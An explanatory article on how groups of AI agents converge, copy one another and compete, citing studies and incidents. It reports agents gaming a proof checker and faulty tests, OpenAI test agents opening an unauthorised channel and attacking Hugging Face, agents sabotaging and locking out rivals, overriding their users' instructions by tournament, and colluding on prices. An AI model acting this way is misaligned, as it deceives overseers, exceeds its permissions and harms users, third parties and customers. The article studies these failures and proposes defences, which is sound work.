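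The roles in the prompts made a bigger difference. Groups of agents playing early-career researchers as equals scored 8.08 for variety, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65, even though the same model played every role. Having a senior leader reduced variety about as much. Senior roles produced more variety than junior ones when nobody was in charge, so seniority alone was not the cause. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. The expert groups' proposals got slightly higher marks for quality, 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88, but DeepSeek-V3 itself judged them.

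### A group preference that single agents did not show

Agents can also settle on a common choice without any leader or group discussion. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied this with the naming game:

1. A program picks two agents at random from a population of 24.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
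3. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ.
4. Each agent keeps a record of its last five games, and the program picks another pair.

Although the prompt mentions only a partner, the whole population agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. The fourth, Meta's older Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement at a similar speed.

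Some letters won far more often than others, even though the letters were equivalent. Ants offered two equal branches, by contrast, settle on each about half the time. Ashery and colleagues traced the reason in a simpler game with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a fair coin. After one game, it nearly always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, so neither letter had gained an advantage.

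The imbalance appeared after two mismatches. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, chose Q next only 45 per cent of the time. By the third game, 56 per cent of all choices were M. As more agents played M, it became more likely to match, so the small imbalance grew until the whole population used M.

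Each agent therefore had the preference, but only after certain histories, so a test of one agent with an empty memory missed it. Running a single agent through the possible short histories revealed it. This check takes little computation, and developers could do it before they deploy many copies. The number of histories grows quickly, though, and Ashery and colleagues found it impractical to trace the cause this way with ten letters.

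They also tested how many stubborn agents, which always played the other letter, it took to overturn an established convention. The share required ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents. An experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25 per cent. No comparable figure exists for language models in general, particularly because the four models tested all date from 2023 and 2024 and every population ran on just one of them. The choice between letters was also harmless; the next section considers whether rule-breaking can spread between agents as well.

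### Making agents less alike

Mixing different models, the obvious remedy, has had disappointing results. The mixed teams in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study shared fewer errors than teams of copies, but still gained little from adding members. Pappu and colleagues found the same tendency to compromise in mixed teams, and Chen and colleagues report that their findings on hierarchy also held in groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Mixing models cannot remove a tendency they all share. It should work better for arbitrary choices such as branch names, because different models favour different options, as they did with the letters in the naming game.

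Varying the context takes fewer resources. A developer can tell each agent to start from a different approach, as Park and colleagues did in the puzzle games. Overload rates varied widely under different personality prompts, which shows that instructions can change behaviour a great deal. Giving agents different documents also makes them less alike, but it creates a hidden profile, in which each agent holds facts the others lack. The group does better only if its members share those facts and act on them.

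A third option is to keep agents apart for a while. When Chen and colleagues had agents write down ideas before any discussion, groups began with more variety. Splitting agents into random subgroups each round kept them criticising one another's ideas for longer. These arrangements ranked the same with GPT-5.1, although that model's ideas stayed within a narrow range however the group was organised. Wang and colleagues found that ten separate teams usually beat one large team, which also favours separation. Both results come from tasks where an agent can make a useful attempt without the others' knowledge. When a decision depends on facts scattered among the agents, it makes more sense for them to write down their evidence separately and then pool all of it before any agent proposes an answer.

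None of these measures would reliably have protected the job queue, because agents running different models would have had the same reason to send requests more often. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. The queue's operator could instead limit each agent to one request every few seconds, which works whether or not the agents cooperate.

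## How behaviour spreads from agent to agent

Agents can behave alike because they run on the same model, or because one of them copied another. Copying usually takes four steps:

1. One agent finds a behaviour that works, such as a way to pass a test without doing the task.
2. It leaves a record where other agents will see it, for instance in a code library or on a message board.
3. Other agents read the record and judge the behaviour by its results, or by what their peers are doing.
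4. Some of them adopt it and leave records of their own.

This is close to stigmergy in ants, except that a saved file does not evaporate.

### A simple contagion model

Whether a behaviour takes off depends on how many new adopters each adopter produces:

new adopters per adopter = agents reached × chance of adoption

Suppose an agent posts a shortcut where ten others read it, and each reader has a 5 per cent chance of adopting it and posting it to ten more. Each adopter then produces 0.5 new ones on average, and the shortcut dies out after about two adopters in total, including the first agent (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If each adopter instead posts it in a library that 40 agents read, each produces two more on average, and after five rounds there are about 63 adopters (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). This assumes the group is large enough that their readers rarely overlap.

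These figures are averages, so even in the second case there is a 13 per cent chance that none of the first 40 readers adopts the shortcut. Growth also slows once most of the agents that might adopt it have done so. According to the formula, a behaviour can be stopped from spreading by reducing either the number of agents that see it or the fraction of those agents that copy it.

### A hundred agents and a flawed checker

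Google DeepMind researchers saw behaviour spread quickly between agents while studying how they collaborate. Paglieri and five colleagues published the case in September 2026, and The Next Web covered it in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a program can check each proof. The agents had a public board, direct messages and a shared library. The system added every proof the checker accepted to the library, where all the agents could study it. The researchers told every agent that the system would detect cheating and give no credit for it.

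In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 conjectures honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the checker that let it pass off unproven conjectures as proven. Agents looking through the library for good techniques found the false proofs and worked out how they had been made. Within half an hour, agents had claimed all 34 remaining conjectures.

| Group | Share of the agents | What they did |
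|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw and dismissed the rule against it |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then used the flaw |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Objected, warned others or reported the flaw |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on honest proofs until none were left to claim |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the flaw, 24 objected to its use and 14 exploited it, so The Next Web goes too far in concluding that the instruction not to cheat "failed entirely". One of the objectors confirmed that the flaw was real, declined to use it, posted a warning and filed a bug report. But the minority that cheated was enough to take every remaining problem.

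The scoring rule helped the cheat spread by giving agents a reason to copy it quickly. Each conjecture locked permanently to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof, so an honest agent could lose a problem while still working on it. One previously honest agent saw the problems running out and wrote that it needed to speed up its cheating. Another had seen its peers cheat without consequence and decided that the threat of detection "now appears to be a bluff".

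The whistleblowers had no way to reverse any of this. They could send complaints to a feedback address that they believed reached the organisers, but nobody read it until the run ended. Some agents called for a boycott, and others asked the organisers to remove the cheats' credit and reopen the problems.

The same behaviour appeared in independent repeat runs, so it was not a fluke. The repeats do not show how often it would happen with other models, or in settings where problems stay open to everyone. At least one agent also suspected that the conjectures were a test of its honesty. The researchers had not set out to study cheating, but agents may behave differently when they think they are being tested.

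### What makes agents copy a cheat

In the DeepMind run, agents could see a working method, the checker's approval, their peers' behaviour and the lack of punishment all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these led them to copy the method. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied such factors one at a time in 17 preregistered experiments. "Reward hacking" means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how work is graded.

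Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Agents in teams could also read a file of the code their teammates had submitted, usually marked "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

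Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96 per cent, and seeing three raised it to 100. The 44 per cent is far above the rate for agents working alone, probably because agents in teams also read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence alone, compared with 4 of 68 given an empty record without the sentence.

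Vaid offers two explanations. The mark of acceptance may act as permission, or the teammate's code may simply show how to pass a test that honest code always fails. There is evidence for both. Agents copied the identical cheat much more often when it was marked as accepted, and they often gave the acceptance as their reason. But most also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which suggests that seeing a method matters even without approval. The following results come from four experiments, so only rows from the same experiment are directly comparable:

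| Experiment | What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | An accepted cheat | 96% |
| Audit | The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Timing of a warning | An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| Timing of a warning | An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |
| Number of warnings | An unmarked cheat and no warning | 76% |
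| Number of warnings | An unmarked cheat and one warning | 15% |
| Number of warnings | An unmarked cheat and two warnings | 2.5% |
| AI reviewer | A cheat that a reviewing agent had almost always rejected | 34% |

A teammate's warning works much better before the system has accepted the cheat than afterwards. Vaid suggests that the DeepMind whistleblowers failed partly because the library was already full of accepted false proofs by the time they spoke up. Warnings also worked better in the team chat than in the file of past submissions, where they made almost no difference.

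Vaid then tested whether a cheat could spread step by step through networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no code marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other 191 agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. When they posted warnings, the share stayed at 12 per cent.

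Some of these agents cheated without copying the planted cheat. Eleven per cent of 191 agents is about 21, but the planted cheat had only six neighbours, so at least 15 agents in the average network cheated in the first round without having seen it. Some had probably concluded from their honest neighbours' failures that correct code would not pass. A follow-up experiment supports this, as 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. In later rounds, agents do appear to have copied their neighbours, because 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On a second problem, however, none of 3,055 agents cheated despite the same kind of planted agent, so the chance of adoption evidently depends a great deal on the task.

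Copying also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so neither company's models are reliably resistant. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments show that copying can be very strong under these conditions, but they don't give a general rate.

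The habit lasted within a conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. Starting new agents between tasks may therefore limit the spread, as long as the files they inherit don't contain the cheat.

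### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents joining in one another's misbehaviour was in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

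OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills. They were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they used the board to look for ways to cheat. About 700 later joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

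The agents divided the work among themselves. One with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it, often through other agents. During the attack, agents specialised in different "lanes", and new coordinators assigned other agents to these lanes. The agents also developed conventions for claiming shared equipment and for telling one another to stop, though these did not always prevent conflicts. Some agents ruined their chances on their own task to gather information for the rest, sometimes after agents acting as recruiters pressured them.

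Participation in the attack rose steeply once it showed results. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, about 20 per cent were involved before one agent's breakthrough and over 90 per cent soon after another agent confirmed it. A post on a public board reaches every reader, so behaviour can spread in one round that would take many rounds if agents met in pairs. However, some of these agents were following assignments and others may have taken part only briefly, so the 90 per cent figure does not measure imitation alone.

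The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents joined anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites an agent, quoted in a talk by OpenAI researchers, that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

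It is hard to say how much of this was contagion. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 were therefore not a typical sample, and the 700 that joined the attack were at most a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had started. Similar agents in the same predicament also kept finding the same solution. The agent that created the board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier, and the practice had continued after OpenAI wiped an older one. The agents probably started communicating because of what they had in common, but the attack spread through their messages to one another.

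The test conditions made the behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unusually persistent research model that the company did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also wrongly concluded that a program would check their transcripts to see how they had solved the task, so they kept looking for a better cheat when a simple one would have worked.

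Wijk and colleagues could not establish several important things:

- They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher told them that agents had learned to collaborate in some settings, and Anderson reports that OpenAI considers such joint training an important cause.
- They could not run the main model themselves, so they could not test how it would behave without a message board or with a different task.
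- They could not tell how the collaboration would have ended. Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and nobody explained why.
- They had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. These made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

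OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. The broad numbers are based on the messages and transcripts and are fairly reliable, but the explanations of why agents joined are less so.

### Ideas designed to spread

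Cheating spread in these cases because it helped agents achieve goals they already had. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to create ideas that would spread from agent to agent without that appeal. A language model wrote many versions of a message and repeatedly improved the most successful ones. Each message promoted an ideology or an action and encouraged agents to pass it on.

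In one test, the researchers gave such a message to one of six agents working on a shared coding project. They counted an agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end. Harmless causes such as whale conservation spread fairly well. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but not at all among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Both kinds of idea spread less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to persuade the rest.

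A second test used a chain of brief meetings. Two agents talked, their conversation history was wiped, and any agent that had saved the idea in its files then met a new agent. If an agent passes the idea on in a share p of its meetings, the contagion formula implies that the idea tends to spread when each converted agent meets more than 1/p others. The most successful messages asked agents to do something specific, such as creating a small advert or deleting files. Agents that had saved such a message in their standing instructions passed it on 55 per cent of the time, so they needed about two meetings each to keep it spreading. Agents that had saved it in an ordinary file passed it on only 17 per cent of the time, mostly because they failed to bring it up, and needed about six meetings each.

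Ideologies tended to change as they spread. For example, a message about American dominance ended up as a remark about agents' dependence on a common type of computer. The message kept spreading after it had lost most of its original meaning, so a count of converted agents can overstate how far the original idea spread.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to each agent's instructions stopped transmission almost completely. The warning still worked when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop messages to overcome it. Some of the warned agents even persuaded the agent that had approached them to delete the idea, so resistance could spread too. Having a task also made agents less likely to spread the idea, largely because converted agents got distracted and forgot to pass the message on. In a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts competed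 for their attention, the same method produced no message that spread well. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no clear success.

They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. The main reservation is that they optimised their messages for two fast, relatively susceptible models, using a simple method that a determined attacker might improve on. Anderson suggests another reading, that researchers may find it hard to invent ideas that would spread in real groups of agents.

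The warning's strong effect may also not carry over to cheating. The agents in Vaid's experiments and in the DeepMind run were also explicitly told not to cheat, and many did so after seeing others succeed. A likely reason is that a warning against a strange ideology fits with everything else an agent is trying to do, while a rule against cheating conflicts with its goal of completing the task. No experiment has yet directly compared the two kinds of instruction.

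A warning may do less against influence that agents do not notice. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied "subliminal prompting", in which text with no apparent connection to a subject makes a model favour that subject. They prompted one of six agents this way and found that the bias spread to the whole network under two arrangements of who could talk to whom, weakening as it spread but not disappearing. Papadopoulos and colleagues give preferences for particular animals as an example of what can spread like this. Such a preference is harmless, but a filter that looks for suspicious ideas would find little in the messages that carry it.

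### Slowing the spread without closing the channel

Paglieri and colleagues argue against cutting off communication between agents, which would be the simplest way to stop them from copying one another. They point out that the library that spread the false proofs also let other agents discover them, and that the first agent found the flaw by itself, so isolation would not have prevented cheating. It might still have prevented much of the copying, since other agents learned the method through the library.

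Isolation is also hard to enforce. The Next Web reports that OpenAI agents took over a German wiki to talk to one another. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute found that separate copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during the institute's tests. If agents are going to communicate anyway, there is a case for giving them a channel that people can read.

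Paglieri and colleagues also doubt that fixing each flaw is enough, because agents that look for flaws can work faster and longer than the people fixing them. They propose treating the shared library as a commons, a resource that many use and any of them can spoil. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities look after such resources, including fisheries and pastures. Communities that succeed tend to have rules that users help make, monitoring, and graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated offences. An agent might lose credit for its first false proof and access to the library after its third.

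The case for sanctions among agents still rests mostly on an analogy with people. A fisherman who loses his licence loses his income, but a penalty may not deter an agent that will stop running in an hour, and its operator can start another copy. Penalties could still help by showing other agents that the rule is enforced. The convert that called the threat of detection a bluff had seen nobody lose credit. In Vaid's experiments, news that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, which is a useful reduction but leaves most agents cheating.

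Acting earlier looks more promising. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and ensuring that honest agents' warnings reach the team before then. A delay between submission and publication would allow time for both. In the contagion model, the delay reduces the number of agents a cheat can reach, and warnings reduce the chance that those agents adopt it. However, good work also takes longer to reach the agents that could build on it.

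Someone also has to read the agents' reports. An open library did not help the 62 agents that never noticed the false proofs, and the agents that did notice sent their reports to an address nobody was monitoring. Even an attentive organiser would have had less than half an hour to respond before no conjectures were left, so a system this fast would need to pause submissions automatically when several agents report the same proof.

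## Agents with different goals: conflict and collusion

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had much the same aim, which was to pass a test. Agents that work for different people often have different aims, and all their users can end up worse off even when each agent serves its own user well. Agents can also cooperate with one another at the expense of other people, such as their users' customers.

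### The public-goods game

Suppose four firms each give an agent 10 units to spend. Each agent can keep the units for its own firm or pay them into a common fund, such as one that maintains a database all four firms use. The fund doubles whatever it receives and shares the total equally among the four firms, including any that paid nothing.

| Agents that contribute | Each contributor's firm gets | Each other firm gets |
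|---|---|---|
| All four | 20 | – |
| Three | 15 | 25 |
| Two | 10 | 20 |
| One | 5 | 15 |
| None | – | 10 |

A firm gets back half a unit for every unit its agent contributes. Keeping all 10 units therefore leaves the firm 5 units better off than contributing them, whatever the other agents do. If all four agents keep their units, each firm ends up with 10 instead of the 20 it would get if they all contributed everything.

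An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice, but it can still be bad for every player. Here the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, since an agent that contributed alone would lower its firm's result from 10 to 5. Full contribution is not an equilibrium, because a lone free-rider gets 25.

Playing the game repeatedly gives agents a way to discourage free-riding. Suppose three agents play 20 rounds under a strict rule. They contribute in the first round, and after that only if all the others contributed in the previous round. A free-rider then gets 25 in the first round and 10 in each of the other 19, a total of 215, while contributing every time would have earned it 400. If the three agents are more forgiving and contribute whenever at least one other agent did in the previous round, the free-rider gets 500. But the forgiving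 agents earn 300 each, compared with 205 for the strict ones, so agents that punish a free-rider also reduce their own earnings.

### Hundreds of agents in social dilemmas

Economists call situations like this social dilemmas. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested how language models handle three of them. The first was the public-goods game. In the second, at least half the group had to contribute to avert a disaster. In the third, players shared a resource, such as a forest, that would run out if too many of them took too much.

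Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program that made the decisions in every round. Half of the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote a total of 9,216 programs. The programs played in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256 for 20 rounds, and received the number of players that had cooperated but not their identities.

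When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the results depended on the model and the game:

- In the public-goods game, Gemini's programs did well even when all of them were selfish. Cooperation among Claude's and GPT's programs collapsed when the share of collective programs fell to about 40 per cent.
- In the disaster game, groups did best when about half the programs were collective. With more than that, they contributed more than they needed to.
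- In the shared-resource game, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, but groups of 64 reached only half of the possible welfare even when every program was collective. Claude's and GPT's collective programs did well at every size.

Willis and colleagues then simulated what happens when people copy whatever works for others. Each of 512 users had an agent with a particular model and attitude. After each set of games, users compared their results with those of a random peer and sometimes switched to the peer's model and attitude. The chance of switching was 50 per cent if both had earned the same and 73 per cent at most if the peer had earned more. After 2,000 generations, the results were as follows, with welfare measured from 0 per cent (the worst possible total) to 100 per cent (the best):

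| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public-goods game, this welfare score equals the share of possible contributions that the agents made, so agents in groups of 64 almost never contributed. The 23 per cent score in the disaster game is no better than the roughly 24 per cent that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes.

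Small groups did better partly by luck. If half the population is collective, about one in 16 groups of four will consist only of collective agents, and these groups earn enough for other users to copy them. A group of 64 has practically no chance of being entirely collective. Larger groups also gave their members less incentive to contribute. The fund always doubled the contributions, so a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. The results therefore do not separate the effect of group size from the effect of a weaker incentive.

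Selection also favoured the less cooperative models. Gemini's selfish programs had done well among themselves in the public-goods game, but in groups of 64, GPT's selfish programs, which hardly ever contributed, ended up as 65 per cent of the population. A developer could build a model that cooperates well with its own copies and still lose users to one that takes advantage of it.

Willis and colleagues present these results as signs of risk, not forecasts. Their agents could not communicate, build a reputation or agree on rules, and the users cared only about payoffs. The models were the smaller ones in their families and ran with low reasoning effort.

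### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Agents doing real work can also interfere with one another directly. Anthropic tested this by giving three copies of one model incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. The program ran on a separate machine. The agents had four hours and did not know about one another at first. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model.

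With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, locked one another out of the machine and hid what they were doing. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop.

Newer models were much more likely to reach an agreement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

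In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that ended in a truce, one agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not always coordinate better, and can also take forceful action faster. Even a short lockout could do a lot of damage on a system that customers were using.

The agents that reached a truce had often worked out that the others were following different instructions and were not hostile. They apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to decide. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals.

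The test provides little evidence about agents from different companies, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices and may agree more easily. The agents could lock one another out only because they had administrator rights. An operator could prevent much of the damage by withholding those rights, whichever model the agents used.

### What the losing agents gave up

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to decide which programming language to use. Each agent built its version of the program, they compared how well the versions performed, and the losers accepted the winner's language. This ended the conflict, but the losing agents dropped their users' instructions without asking the users.

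A user might have wanted Go for a good reason, such as that the firm's programmers know it and would have to maintain the program for years. A speed test does not measure that. The choice of test was also not neutral, because the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem fair to the others but would probably favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

Stopping to ask a person and holding a tournament both count as truces, but only the first lets the users decide. In a tournament the agents decide, and a user may not find out until the program arrives in the wrong language. The 98 per cent figure therefore shows that Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached an agreement with one another, but not whether they served their users.

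The experiment also did not test what a losing agent would do if its user told it to return to the original plan. The agent would then have to either break its agreement with the other agents or disobey its user.

### Sellers that stop competing

Sellers face much the same dilemma as the players in the public-goods game. They all do well if they all charge a high price, but each can gain by undercutting the others. The difference is that when sellers cooperate, their customers pay higher prices.

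Suppose two sellers buy a product for 10 and sell it for 14 to 100 customers. The customers always choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal, so each seller earns 50 × 4 = 200 per round. A seller that charges 13.99 gets all the customers and earns 399. But if its rival then charges 10 in every later round, neither seller earns anything again.

Whether undercutting is worthwhile depends on how much a seller cares about later rounds. Let δ be the value it places on a unit of profit one round from now, compared with a unit today. If n sellers share a total profit of π equally and keep the price high for ever, each expects

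(π/n) / (1 − δ)

A seller that undercuts gets about π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is therefore the better choice if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

When sellers compete on price for a single round, the only equilibrium is a price at or just above cost. Patient sellers that meet repeatedly can sustain a high price without any agreement, but they are less likely to manage it when there are many of them. With two sellers, each must value profit in the next round at least 0.5 times as much as the same profit now, and this threshold rises to 0.8 for five sellers and 0.875 for eight.

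Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game of this kind, gave them identical costs, and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Agents that could not send messages matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but does not report how far the matched prices were above cost.

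The idea that software can learn to keep prices high is older than language-model agents. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and his colleagues showed that this was possible with Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much each choice tends to earn. Two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts. But they needed long training and rivals could easily exploit them, so some economists doubted that firms would use them.

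In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) showed that language models can set prices above the competitive level without that training. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They saw each other's past prices but could not communicate, and their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit without mentioning cooperation. Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. When the instructions repeated the profit goal, total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales.

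To test one reason for the high prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by charging less over several rounds, like the punishment in the example above. High prices also appeared with the newer GPT-5.2.

In these experiments the two agents were usually alike. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mainly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, while a "short-sighted" one mainly sought immediate profit.

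| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. The fall from three sellers to five fits the formula, but the rise from two to three does not. One possible reason is that the competitive price used as the benchmark tends to fall as sellers join.

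The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents kept prices high if they chose a new price every round and saw the full list of past prices. Agents that worked from summaries, and updated a set of price probabilities only every 25 or 50 rounds, drove prices down towards cost when they competed against agents of the same kind. An authority that inspected only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

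Agents can also avoid competition by splitting up a market. In a Cournot market, firms decide how much to produce, and the price depends on the total supply. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model agents selling several products in such a market divided the products among themselves.

Agreements between sellers can be fragile. In a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), all three paid $1.50 for a drink, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then lowered its own price to $2.14. The cut cost Sol one cent per bottle and could win it the other sellers' customers. Even so, Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude,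 break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated markets. Keppo and colleagues cite one field study, by Stephanie Assad and others, in which pricing software raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. This fits the finding that collusion is easier between similar sellers, but it does not show how language-model agents would behave in a real market.

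### When matching prices are collusion

Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, because competition also produces them. If every seller pays 10 per item and customers always buy from the cheapest seller, all the sellers end up charging a little over 10. To tell collusion from competition, an observer needs to know how high the prices are and why they stay there.

| What the sellers do | Likely explanation | Example |
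|---|---|---|
| Charge the same price, close to cost | Competition | Most simple learning programs tested by Bichler and colleagues |
| Keep prices high while learning only from their own profits | Independent adaptation | Two programs using a rule called UCB |
| Keep prices high and respond to a rival's cut with lower prices | Tacit collusion, without an agreement | The GPT-4 agents of Fish and colleagues |
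| Agree on a minimum price in messages | Explicit collusion | Anthropic's agents with a private channel |

Prices can stay high even when neither seller takes the other into account. UCB, a rule for choosing prices, uses only the seller's own profits and favours prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried. When two UCB programs competed, prices stayed 93 per cent of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. A plausible reason is that both programs try similar prices at similar times, so neither learns how much it could gain by undercutting the other.

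Competition law generally targets agreements or other contact between firms. Sellers that only watch one another and expect price cuts to backfire are therefore harder to prosecute, although their customers may pay just as much. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Fish and colleagues define it more broadly, to include cases where learning programs produce prices above the competitive level without being designed to.

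The two definitions suit different purposes. A court deciding whether to punish a firm has good reason to ask what the firm knew and agreed to. A regulator trying to protect customers can look at the prices themselves, and can test the agents in ways rarely possible with people. It could run copies of the agents in a simulated market, make one cut its price, and see how the others respond. It could also hide rivals' prices from the agents to see whether the high prices depend on the agents watching one another. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, giving one agent less data had a large effect, which suggests that the high prices do depend on this.

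### Why cooperation, toughness and obedience pull apart

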